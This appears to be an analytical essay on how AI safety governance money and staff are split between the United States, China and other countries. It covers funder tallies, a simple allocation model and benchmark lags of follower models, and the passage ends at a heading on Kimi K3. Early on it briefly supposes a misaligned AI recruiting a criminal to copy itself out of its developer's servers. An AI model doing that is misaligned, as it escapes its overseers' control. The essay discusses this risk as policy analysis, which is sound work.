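# Dividing AI Safety Governance Effort Between the United States, China and the Rest of the World

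## The choice and how to reason about it

AI safety governance uses laws, technical standards, export controls, testing and treaties to steer how companies and governments build and use advanced artificial intelligence, so that it does not cause severe harm. People who do this work, or pay for it, have to decide where to do it. A foundation can fund policy staff in Washington or a research centre in Nairobi. A government can send diplomats to press the White House for tighter rules, or put the same effort into preparing its own hospitals and power grid for AI-assisted attacks. Advocates choose which legislature to lobby. People starting their careers choose which country to work in, and many need a visa to work there.

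The effort to be divided consists of money, staff and political capital, meaning the limited trust and favours a group can draw on when it asks officials for something. Money moves easily between countries. Staff move less easily. Foreigners have fewer openings in American government work, for example, according to *AI policy in the US government*, by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Political capital hardly transfers at all, since a reputation built in Ottawa counts for little in Beijing.

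The choice is difficult because two countries build the leading systems, but those systems affect every country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that a small number of countries still account for most advanced model development and large-scale computing power. American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 30, according to the United Nations University. Use is much more widespread, though uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

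The frontier states, currently the United States and China, are the countries whose companies build the most capable AI systems. A middle power, such as the UK, Japan or the Netherlands, has substantial wealth, expertise or a strong position in the supply chain but no developer that rivals the American and Chinese ones. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company.) No middle power can match the United States or China at every level from chips to applications, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes. A recipient state is any country that gets advanced AI mainly by importing chips, buying access or downloading models. Most middle powers are recipient states, as are Kenya and Brazil.

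### Misuse, misalignment and time

Where effort should go depends on the harm it has to prevent. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example to break into a hospital's computers or to make a biological weapon. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, up to the point where humans lose control of it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by the adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. They add that one incident can involve both. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's servers.

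Misalignment and misuse call for work in different places. Only the organisation that trains a system can change the aims it ends up with, so most work on misalignment has to reach developers, and the leading developers are in frontier states. Misuse can be reduced at more points. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and guard the model against theft, while a recipient state can patch its software and screen orders for synthetic DNA whatever the developers do. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that misuse may hit middle powers earliest and hardest, because their populations are rich enough to be worth attacking and their governments are slow to prepare. He offers no incident data for this prediction, but the mechanism is plausible.

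However, a company or faction that used its own AI systems to seize power would also be misusing them, though Shah and colleagues' definition leaves this case out because it covers only users who act against the developer's wishes. Anyone who fears this kind of misuse most has a reason to work in Washington or Beijing, even if misalignment does not worry them.

The choice depends partly on timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will reach a transformative level, such as automating AI research. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals worth about $10 million, assumes that systems able to automate AI research will probably arrive within a decade, perhaps much sooner, and that the first will "almost certainly" come from the United States or China. On short timelines,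 work that takes ten years to produce results loses most of its value. That counts against building a university field in a country that lacks one. It also counts against the slower routes in Washington. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* advises people who expect the key decisions within three to five years to prefer short master's programmes and fellowships to law degrees and doctorates.

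The other measure of time is follower lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a leading system and its appearing in a follower's system or in an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Rules on a few leading developers hold back a dangerous capability for about as long as this lag, which could be years or only a few months. If it is a few months, the countries exposed to the capability need defences ready by then. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) bases its advice to governments on a closely related quantity, the "frontier premium", or the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. It recommends a different strategy for each combination of frontier premium and speed of progress.

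### Where an organisation sits and whose conduct it tries to change

An organisation may be based in one country and try to influence another. A London group that tests American models, or drafts safety standards for a Californian company, is based in a middle power but focuses on a frontier state. A Californian foundation that pays for a regulator's training in Nairobi does the reverse. Counting staff by city is therefore a poor guide to whose behaviour they are trying to change.

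Much of the argument about middle powers is about what safety advocates there should try to change. Leicht complains that advocates in Europe and elsewhere have used their own governments to try to influence American and Chinese developers. He wants them to stay where they are and help those governments cope with AI as it arrives. A Canadian reader of his essay wrote in a forum post, *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, that until then the only path they could see was a highly competitive job at an American organisation. lamparita (2026), writing from Latin America in *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, asked whether making a big impact required emigrating to the United States. Both could in principle have worked remotely on American companies, or on their own governments.

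Some work tries to influence one government or company in order to influence another. A campaign for a European law aimed at American companies, for example, tries to change EU lawmakers' decisions first and the companies' decisions second. It makes sense to classify such work by its first target, and to ask separately how much influence carries over to the second.

### The next unit of effort

Funders who compare causes usually ask about importance, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives these exact meanings. Importance (there called scale) is how much good would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability, broadly how much extra effort would change the outcome, becomes the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives.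 With suitable units the three multiply to give the good that one extra person or dollar does:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra dollar)

The answer depends on where the next dollar would do the most good, which may not be the place that matters most. The United States could matter far more than all the recipient states together, and the next dollar could still do more in Brazil if Washington already had plenty of capable people working on the problem. The reverse could also be true. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, applies this reasoning to global health. It moves money towards whichever area offers more benefit per extra dollar until the returns are equal. In her example, a funder choosing between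 malaria in Africa and childhood cancer in the United States funds malaria first and turns to cancer only once the cheapest chances to save lives from malaria have run out. Health funders can compare areas this way because they measure benefits in a common unit, years of healthy life. AI governance has no such unit, so any comparison between a bill in Sacramento and a testing body in Tokyo rests on judgement.

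Neglectedness can mislead. It is a good sign only if others have neglected a place for bad reasons, as 80,000 Hours concedes. Counts of existing effort also usually omit people who do the work under another name. For example, a ministry that protects banks against ordinary hackers is already helping to defend against AI misuse. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the method, objects to assuming diminishing returns. In a country with a single AI policy specialist, a second and a third may well achieve more than the first did, because they can cover for each other and a minister's office will take a team more seriously than an individual.

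### A small model

Suppose nonetheless that returns diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of effort in a place adds the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt offers theoretical reasons to expect this in fields made up of many different kinds of problems, and gives lobbying for a range of related policy changes as an example. If the problems' difficulty spans several orders of magnitude, and harder problems are not systematically more valuable, then each tenfold range of difficulty takes ten times as much effort to work through as the one below it and yields roughly the same total benefit.

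Call the effort in place *i* x_i, and let its benefit be v_i × ln(x_i), where v_i measures how much that place offers. One extra unit there adds v_i ÷ x_i. At the best split this quantity is the same everywhere, since otherwise moving a unit from one place to another would gain something. So the best share for each place is proportional to v_i, which in this case is

t_i × (w_A·a_i + w_U·b_i)

Here t_i is tractability, and w_A and w_U are the weights a person puts on misalignment and misuse, which sum to 1. a_i is the share of misalignment risk that governance can address through place *i*, and b_i is the same for misuse.

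The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose frontier states have a = 0.95 and b = 0.6, everywhere else has a = 0.05 and b = 0.4, and tractability is equal. Someone who puts a weight of 0.8 on misalignment gets 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88 for frontier states and 0.12 for the rest.

| Illustrative assumptions | Frontier states | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment weight 0.8, equal tractability | 88% | 12% |
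| Misalignment weight 0.2, equal tractability | 67% | 33% |
| Weight 0.8, tractability in frontier states halved | 79% | 21% |
| Weight 0.2, tractability in frontier states halved | 50% | 50% |
| Weight 0.2, equal tractability, short follower lag (b = 0.3 and 0.7) | 43% | 57% |

On these inputs, someone worried mainly about misalignment should want most effort aimed at frontier states unless influencing them is at least about seven times harder than influencing other governments, at which point the split is even. For someone worried mainly about misuse, the split becomes even at a much smaller difference in difficulty, and a short follower lag shifts most of the effort to other governments.

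The United States and China may not be equally open to influence, and treating them as a single group hides any difference. If each accounts for half of the 0.88, and extra effort achieves a quarter as much in China as in the United States, the best split is about 66% for the United States, 16% for China and 18% for everyone else.

These shares are for everyone's combined effort, so a single donor should not copy them. Suppose the field already spends 95 units on frontier states and 5 elsewhere, and the best split is 88/12. The next unit then does about 2.6 times as much good elsewhere as on frontier states, and a newcomer with 5 units should spend all of them elsewhere. If the field already stood at 70/30, the same newcomer with the same beliefs should spend everything on frontier states. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* makes this argument about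 small donors in general. The current distribution of effort therefore matters as much as any of the weights. Tractability also varies by person. For a Brazilian lawyer, t is probably higher in Brasília than in Washington, whatever it is for the field.

### Where the model breaks down

The logarithm is itself a guess. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail at the beginning and end of a field, and that it assumes no single success dwarfs the others. Safety governance is just beginning in many recipient states, and one treaty between Washington and Beijing might outweigh everything else. The split also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In one of his simulations, doubling the effort cut the value of the next unit by a factor of only 1.4, whereas a logarithm would have halved it. With returns of that shape, the 88/12 split becomes roughly 98/2. If doubling the effort cut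 the value to a quarter, the split would be 73/27.

"Everywhere else" also groups the Netherlands, whose machines the chip industry depends on, with countries that have no AI policy staff. 80,000 Hours cautions that narrow, well-chosen problems tend to do better than broad ones in this kind of comparison, so a specific project in The Hague may beat the average American project even when the category as a whole does not. The formula also omits the third class of risk in Bengio and colleagues' survey, systemic harm such as disruption of labour markets. Leicht expects the worst of that in middle powers, which cannot tax American AI companies to support workers those companies displace, so including it would raise middle powers' share.

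The most serious omission is that work in one place can change the other. Mere complementarity is harmless. *When causes multiply* shows that if two kinds of effort multiply each other, in the way labour and capital do in economists' standard production function, the best split still follows the ratio of their tractabilities. Spillovers are what change the answer. Suppose each unit spent elsewhere also does the work of *k* units in frontier states. With the 88/12 inputs, the best share for the rest of the world becomes 12% ÷ (1 − k). At k = 0.5 that is 24%. If the spillover is harmful, at k = −0.5, it is 8%. (The formula never falls to zero, but only because a logarithm makes the first unit of effort anywhere look infinitely valuable.)

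Nobody knows whether *k* is positive or negative, or how large it is. Astralis Foundation points to the EU's AI Act, which set the first binding rules aimed at frontier companies, and to the British AI safety institute, which other governments copied. Both examples suggest that *k* is positive. Leicht thinks it has turned negative because American advocates now have to answer the charge that they want to import European regulation, and he expects this to get worse as AI becomes a bigger political issue. In *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well*, an adviser describes a conference wargame in which American and Chinese players ignored the European team's policies until, near the end, both signed its treaty to halt the race to superintelligence. This is encouraging, but one wargame is very little evidence. A reply to *When causes multiply* suggests that knowledge and reputation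 are a better place to look for spillovers. Both pass between advocacy groups in different countries long before national policy changes, and they can do harm as easily as good.

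## How safety funders and staff are spread across countries

Nobody keeps a complete record of how much money and how many people go into AI safety in each country. The best list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where donors make grants publicly. In the bulletin, last updated on 1 November, Manifund estimates that thirteen funders gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

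| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | a guess from its statements about planned grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | a target in hiring material it has since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | the most it plans to give to all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100M | a job advertisement |
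| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | private communication |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | mostly estimates |

Few of these figures record money that has been paid out. For Coefficient's 2025 total, Manifund added up two public grant lists, $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks in general. The lists are incomplete and leave out, for example, a 2026 grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses a different category, "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 and is expected to exceed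 $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of the previous year.

Some figures in the table are much less reliable than others. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes defences against pandemics and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of them. The $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, also covers animal welfare. Manifund gives no separate figure for governance, so all the shares below describe AI safety money as a whole.

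Some money is also counted twice. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who gives away his fortune with Cari Tuna mainly through Coefficient, is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and about $5 million of Lightcone's. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants on Manifund's site. Removing all these overlaps would cut the total by about $50 million, or less than 3%, so Manifund is right that they hardly affect it. They do show how much the funding depends on Moskovitz and Tuna, who provide more than half of it.

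### Tracing grants to countries

Manifund also maintains Trace, a database of 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion. *Announcing Trace* describes searches by recipient, funder and cause, but not by country. Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigns most of the cause labels and that some fund totals are guesses. A few donors record geography. Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation* entry, for example, lists the region of a 2025 grant of $110,000 for AI Safety Asia as "Asia". Founders Pledge (2026) describes grants in terms of the government bodies they are meant to help, namely the American and British testing institutes and the EU's AI Office.

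The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the best place to attempt a breakdown, because it publishes each recommended grant with the amount and the charity that will receive it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers $34.3 million, all from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype. There is no column for country, so any tally means looking at where each organisation mainly works. On that basis about $2.7 million went to the UK, $2.0 million to continental Europe and $0.9 million to Kenya, Singapore, Canada and Israel together. The other 84% went to organisations in the United States or to ones with no obvious home, such as AI Safety Camp. Even if all of the homeless ones counted as foreign, the American share would still be about three quarters. (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI at about 86% of the round, with most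 of the rest going to biosecurity and other causes. Leaving those out would shift the shares only slightly.)

The location of the charity that receives a grant is a poor guide to where the work happens. The Kenyan ILINA Program gets its $369,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which also receives the Oxford China Policy Lab's funding. Together with two British groups that use American charities, they account for $2.4 million, more than two fifths of the money that left the United States by the tally above. Sorting the grants by the recipient's legal address would miss this money.

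Sorting recipients by the place they aim to influence is even harder. Seven work mainly on American policy and together received about $5.7 million. They include the AI Policy Institute, which polls American voters, and a technology and security centre at the think tank RAND. Three that work largely on EU rules and standards received about $1 million. The Oxford lab, the only recipient with China in its name, received $719,000. Much of the remaining money pays for technical research, which developers, most of them American, might use without any government having to act.

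No comparable tally is possible for Coefficient, which is a far more important funder. The large grants it has named in 2026 include two to American organizations: $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory in California. But these grants are too few to represent a billion dollars of giving, and the public list omits some of the biggest. Money that crosses borders is also hard to assign to one country. The £27 million pool that UK AISI runs for alignment research contains money from American companies and from the Canadian and Australian governments. Manifund's totals also leave out a promise by the chipmaker Nvidia of $250 million in computing over five years for British research on the safety of AI agents.

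### Astralis

Most large funders choose a problem and then look for people working on it wherever they are. Astralis is unusual because it also chooses regions. It has a British non-profit and a Swedish sister foundation. It concentrates on safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and on policy and research in Europe. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub, the Simon Institute in Geneva and the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI.

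An early recruitment notice from Astralis Foundation described a venture led by one major European philanthropist, with $15 to $45 million planned for the first year. When Astralis later advertised for someone to run its international fund, in *AI Governance Fund Lead*, the fund had raised $5.8 million from five donors and passed it to 11 organisations. According to Manifund, Astralis as a whole raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. In August 2026, Astralis reported mobilising over $60 million that year and was aiming for $100 million.

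Astralis will supply about 5.4% of Manifund's 2026 total if it gets there, and 3.3% if it stops at $60 million. Either figure is an upper limit on its money for those regions, since Astralis also advises on grants elsewhere and does not publish how much goes to China, Singapore or Europe. Money for those places is also available from other sources, such as the Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund, which plans to spend €50 million over three to seven years with no geographic restriction.

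Astralis gives two reasons for its choice. The first is that European and Chinese rules will help to shape AI everywhere, but money and expertise there are scarce relative to that influence. The second is that European capital "commands a premium". Critics are likely to question whose interests a Brussels think tank represents if it takes American money, and a Chinese institute has more to fear from that question. By early 2025, Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient, had stopped funding many non-American think tanks that were nervous about appearing to be under American influence. The same amount of money may therefore achieve more when it comes from a European donor. That is a good reason for European donors to specialise, but Astralis has not published evidence that its grantees did better than they would have with American money.

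### Staff and papers

Staff counts give a very different picture from the grants. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did non-technical work, the post's term for policy, governance and advocacy. To make the estimate, the author found organisations with the help of an AI research tool, then visited each one's website and guessed how many of its staff worked on safety.

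The non-technical list has 45 organisations with 489 staff. The second column below shows them by headquarters. The third column comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University that counts research papers.

| | SFF grants, 2025 | Governance and advocacy staff, 2025 | Safety papers with an author there, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | up to 84% | 37% | 21% |
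| UK | 8% | 30% | 4% |
| Continental Europe | 6% | 18% | Germany 5%, France 2%, Italy 2% |
| China | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Elsewhere | 3% | none listed | India 4%, Canada 3%, Australia 2%, Japan 2% |
| No clear home | in the US row | 9% | not known |

Nearly half of the listed governance staff work in the UK or continental Europe. Some are government staff, including 50 at the EU's AI Office and 25 at the British institute. Many of the others work in London and try to influence American companies, so counting staff by the country they try to influence would put the US share well above 37%.

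The list has serious gaps. It contains no governance organisation in Africa, India, Latin America or South-East Asia, although ILINA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub were receiving grants at the time. Its technical half includes only one Chinese group, ten people at Peking University. A researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a laboratory at Berkeley, commented that many Chinese groups were missing, including one in Beijing with "safety" in its name. He also said his own centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Another commenter, from a Cambridge centre with 25 people on the list, thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks that concern safety funders. The list therefore seems to overcount some groups as well as omit others, but the gaps in China look by far the largest.

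According to ETO's data, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing appear on 588 safety papers from 2019 to 2024, second only to Carnegie Mellon's 646, and Tsinghua has the most highly cited papers. Chinese authors contributed to 6,772 papers, more than half the American total of 11,829. Their yearly output grew by 365% over the period, while American output grew by 66%. India's output grew by 1,481%, from a low base, but Indian papers average 13 citations against 48 for American ones, so the 4% in the table probably overstates India's weight in the field.

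ETO defines safety much more broadly than misalignment. Its *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, lists data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the prominent topics. A Tsinghua paper on fair credit scoring would count, though no funder in the Manifund bulletin would consider it part of their field. ETO excludes papers published only in Chinese. A paper with authors in two countries counts for both, and some papers have no recorded nationality. For 2017 to 2022, ETO gave the United States 40% and China 12%. In its newer figures, the American share is half as large and the Chinese share is unchanged. Growth elsewhere might explain part of the difference, but ETO has also revised its data, so the two sets of figures should not be read as a trend.

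China appears to have almost no safety staff according to the staff list, but it appears second only to the United States on the paper count. Whether China is neglected therefore depends on which kind of work a funder has in mind. Plenty of Chinese academics research how to make models robust. For advice to officials about losing control of AI systems, the count of 35 governance staff at four Chinese organisations is probably closer to the true number, though still too low.

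### Why people recommend the United States

80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) makes the argument that has sent many people into American policy careers. It claims that the US government will probably become involved in how companies develop and deploy advanced AI, because governments usually intervene when a technology changes society quickly and because the armed forces will want AI. The government spends about $6.4 trillion a year and can regulate, tax, block investments or demand priority for its contracts. Only a handful of its employees understand advanced AI, so a competent person who joins can expect more influence than a newcomer to a crowded field.

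80,000 Hours estimates individual influence by dividing the budget that Congress sets each year by the roughly 12,000 senior executives and political appointees, which gives $100 million or more each. It also estimates that people spend about 6% of an average Washington career in the senior executive service. Both estimates are crude, and 80,000 Hours says the budget figure is closer to an upper bound because several people share control of the same money. Its other evidence is interviews with federal employees, who recalled saving or redirecting large sums, though it could not check their stories. They also said they had more often stopped a bad policy than started a good one.

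In 2025, 80,000 Hours still thought the American government might be the most important actor, with the White House especially influential because it can act within hours in a crisis. Neglectedness is now the weaker part of the argument. In its 2019 guide, 80,000 Hours saw room for hundreds more people, but the field has since grown quickly, most visibly in the places it recommended. That does not make the advice wrong, but the 2019 assessment does not account for people who joined later, including those the guide persuaded.

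80,000 Hours makes a separate case for work on relations between the United States and China. If each country fears that the other will develop advanced AI first, both have an incentive to cut safety research, and even a mistaken belief in a race can start one. Neither country can fix this alone, so people who understand both governments could be very valuable. This case calls for fewer people than the first, because a few well-placed experts can serve many negotiators and funders, but such people are much rarer.

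### Who is allowed to do the work

Citizenship limits which governments people can work for. Most White House jobs need a security clearance, which can take more than a year and, as 80,000 Hours warns, may be harder to get for anyone with worrying foreign ties. An Indian or Brazilian who accepts the argument for focusing on the United States may be able to act on it only from a think tank or a company. This probably helps explain why London has 30% of governance staff, since it has many of the jobs for people who want to influence American developers but cannot join the American government.

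Similar rules restrict funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend grants to charities anywhere except in nations "considered adversarial to the US", and it can normally invest in or fund companies only in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia. It does not list the adversarial nations, but China is presumably among them. That would explain the zero in the table better than any judgement about Chinese work, and also why Tallinn's China funding went to Oxford.

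### The shortage of grantmakers

Funders have plenty of money and few people to decide where it goes. The staff numbers in Manifund's table add up to about 140 full-time equivalents, including a share of operations and communications staff. Together they handle $1.85 billion, or about $13 million per person. Coefficient says limited staff time is the main thing that stops it from doing more. To save staff time, it now approves most grants with one signature besides the investigator's, and it once committed $10 million twelve days after the first conversation.

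Pressure to spend quickly favours countries that funders already know. Renewing a Californian laboratory's grant at double the size takes a few calls to people the grantmaker has met. A $100,000 grant to a new group in Jakarta may take longer, because someone has to find the group, read its work in another language, ask around about its founders and check that the money can legally be sent. Most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026, and a grantmaker told to spend quickly will tend to make more grants of that kind.

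Open applications are supposed to correct for this by letting people apply whom the funders don't already know. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) argues that they turn up projects nobody would have thought to ask for. But the six funders that Manifund marks as taking general applications account for only 8% of its 2026 total. Coefficient also runs open calls on particular subjects, which helps a little.

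Hiring could relieve the shortage both at home and abroad, and job advertisements show where funders want to add staff. In one recruitment round, Coefficient Giving sought several grantmakers for American policy and one China specialist. Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026) advertised one to three posts and called American policy one of the funder's main priorities. Astralis Foundation, by contrast, offered grantmakers a choice of fields that included Asia, European policy and middle powers, the subject of its $10 million call for proposals.

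### Judgement or accident

The American lead mainly reflects funders' judgement, not a preference for funding work close to home. Jaan Tallinn is Estonian, but his money went mostly to the United States, and the advertisements show that Coefficient and Longview chose American policy deliberately. That judgement is reasonable for someone who worries chiefly about misalignment.

The more accidental part of this concentration comes from who knows whom. The OpenAI Foundation's fifteen vacancies in November were all in San Francisco. BlueDot moved its headquarters there in 2026 and is building a campus for more than 200 people. Founders who live nearby meet grantmakers socially, while founders in Nairobi have to write to them. This puts the Nairobi founders at a disadvantage even if no donor believes Kenyan work is worth less.

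Spending on China does not match the first section's worked example, which gave China 16% of all effort even with influence there four times harder to get. China-focused work got about 2% of the 2025 Survival and Flourishing round. Astralis's funding must make the share across the whole field higher, but Astralis does not disclose by how much. A funder could defend 2% by arguing that outsiders achieve almost nothing in China. Legal barriers and a lack of specialists seem a likelier explanation, since most funders who recommend work on US–China relations do not say it is hopeless.

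There is little sign that other funders decided how to split their money between countries. Manifund's profiles list no funder with a target for each country's share, apart from Astralis's choice of regions.

### Money from the Anthropic listing

All these totals predate the stock market debut of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It listed on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever". Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes had estimated that each held a little over 1.8% of the company, so the pledges covered about a tenth of it. New shares have since diluted that, but if the pledges now cover 8%, they would be worth $140 billion at the first-day price. If the founders spent 1% of that on AI safety each year, they would increase the 2026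 total by three quarters. Other employees have also promised shares.

The pledged money may not arrive, because the pledges are not legally binding, the donors may prefer to fund medicine or global poverty relief, and share prices could fall. In 2022, safety groups hired people on the strength of grants from the FTX Future Fund, then lost the money when the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed. A similar loss would do the most harm to a new institute in a country with only one donor.

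New funding, if it comes, will tend to follow existing organisations, because they can absorb it. Coefficient Giving says that groups need time to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more than one in two years, and it is therefore expanding groups now. The case for early funding is even stronger where there are no groups to expand. Donors who found American work crowded could fund work in a city such as Delhi or Jakarta only if someone had already built an organisation there.

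The new donors will also have a stake in one American developer, Anthropic, and are likely to favour technical research of the kind it does over campaigns to halt or restrict companies like it. A European regulator might reasonably distrust a think tank they funded. Coefficient has tried to avoid a similar suspicion by donating its shares in the for-profit AI companies it backs to the Against Malaria Foundation. Astralis, the one big fund that concentrates on Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Unless Astralis changes that rule, it cannot accept money from the largest new source of AI safety funding.

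## How far followers trail the leading models

The case for spending most safety money on American developers is stronger the longer other developers take to catch up. The best evidence of how long they take comes from the models released since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the parameters of its reasoning model R1.

Chinese models trail American ones, and open-weight models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI notes that the two gaps look alike because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while frontier American models stay closed. The gaps can still differ because there are exceptions in both countries. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its parameters, and OpenAI published the parameters of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

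The China lag is how long rules on American companies alone would cover every developer at the frontier. The open-weight lag is how long it takes before a criminal anywhere can run a frontier capability on rented hardware with the safeguards removed. If Beijing ordered its companies to stop publishing model parameters, the open-weight lag would probably grow while the China lag stayed the same.

### Measuring a lag in months

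The simplest method compares scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The evaluator finds the earlier leading model that scored about as well as the follower and counts the months between their releases. However, developers choose which scores to advertise, and they can train their models towards well-known tests. When the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself.

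The same gap between models can look small or large depending on the test. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's unpublished test, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

Capability indices reduce this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026, up slightly from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The test favors the follower, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in just 5% of the resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score,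 the average lag rose to six months.

On the index, open models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch warns that its figures may understate the true gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their best closed models. Six or seven months is therefore a better working estimate than four.

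Chinese models have trailed the leading models by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI, which counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point. The longest gap was the time it took a Chinese developer to pass GPT-4. When Epoch published this average, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot, had done so by January 2026, about nine months after o3's release. In Epoch's newer scores, its successor Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, falls between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), so it is five to eight months behind. The averages of seven months for China and four for open models come from different tests on largely the same models, so the difference between them is weak evidence that China trails by more than open models do.

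The government evaluator CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers. It scored the model using item response theory, a statistical method borrowed from school examinations that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which tasks each model solves. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and on hacking tasks it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Two months before this evaluation, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models.

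CAISI is not neutral. Its parent agency, NIST, says it publishes evaluations of Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan and that its work is meant to secure American leadership in AI. But British results on hacking are close to CAISI's. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

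| Evaluator | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only, June 2026 | 4 months |
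| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) took a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's latest AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3% in October. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast scores on that scale were rising. Percentage gaps can also look tiny because models have nearly solved the test, as the mathematics scores above show.

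### The dispute over Kimi K3

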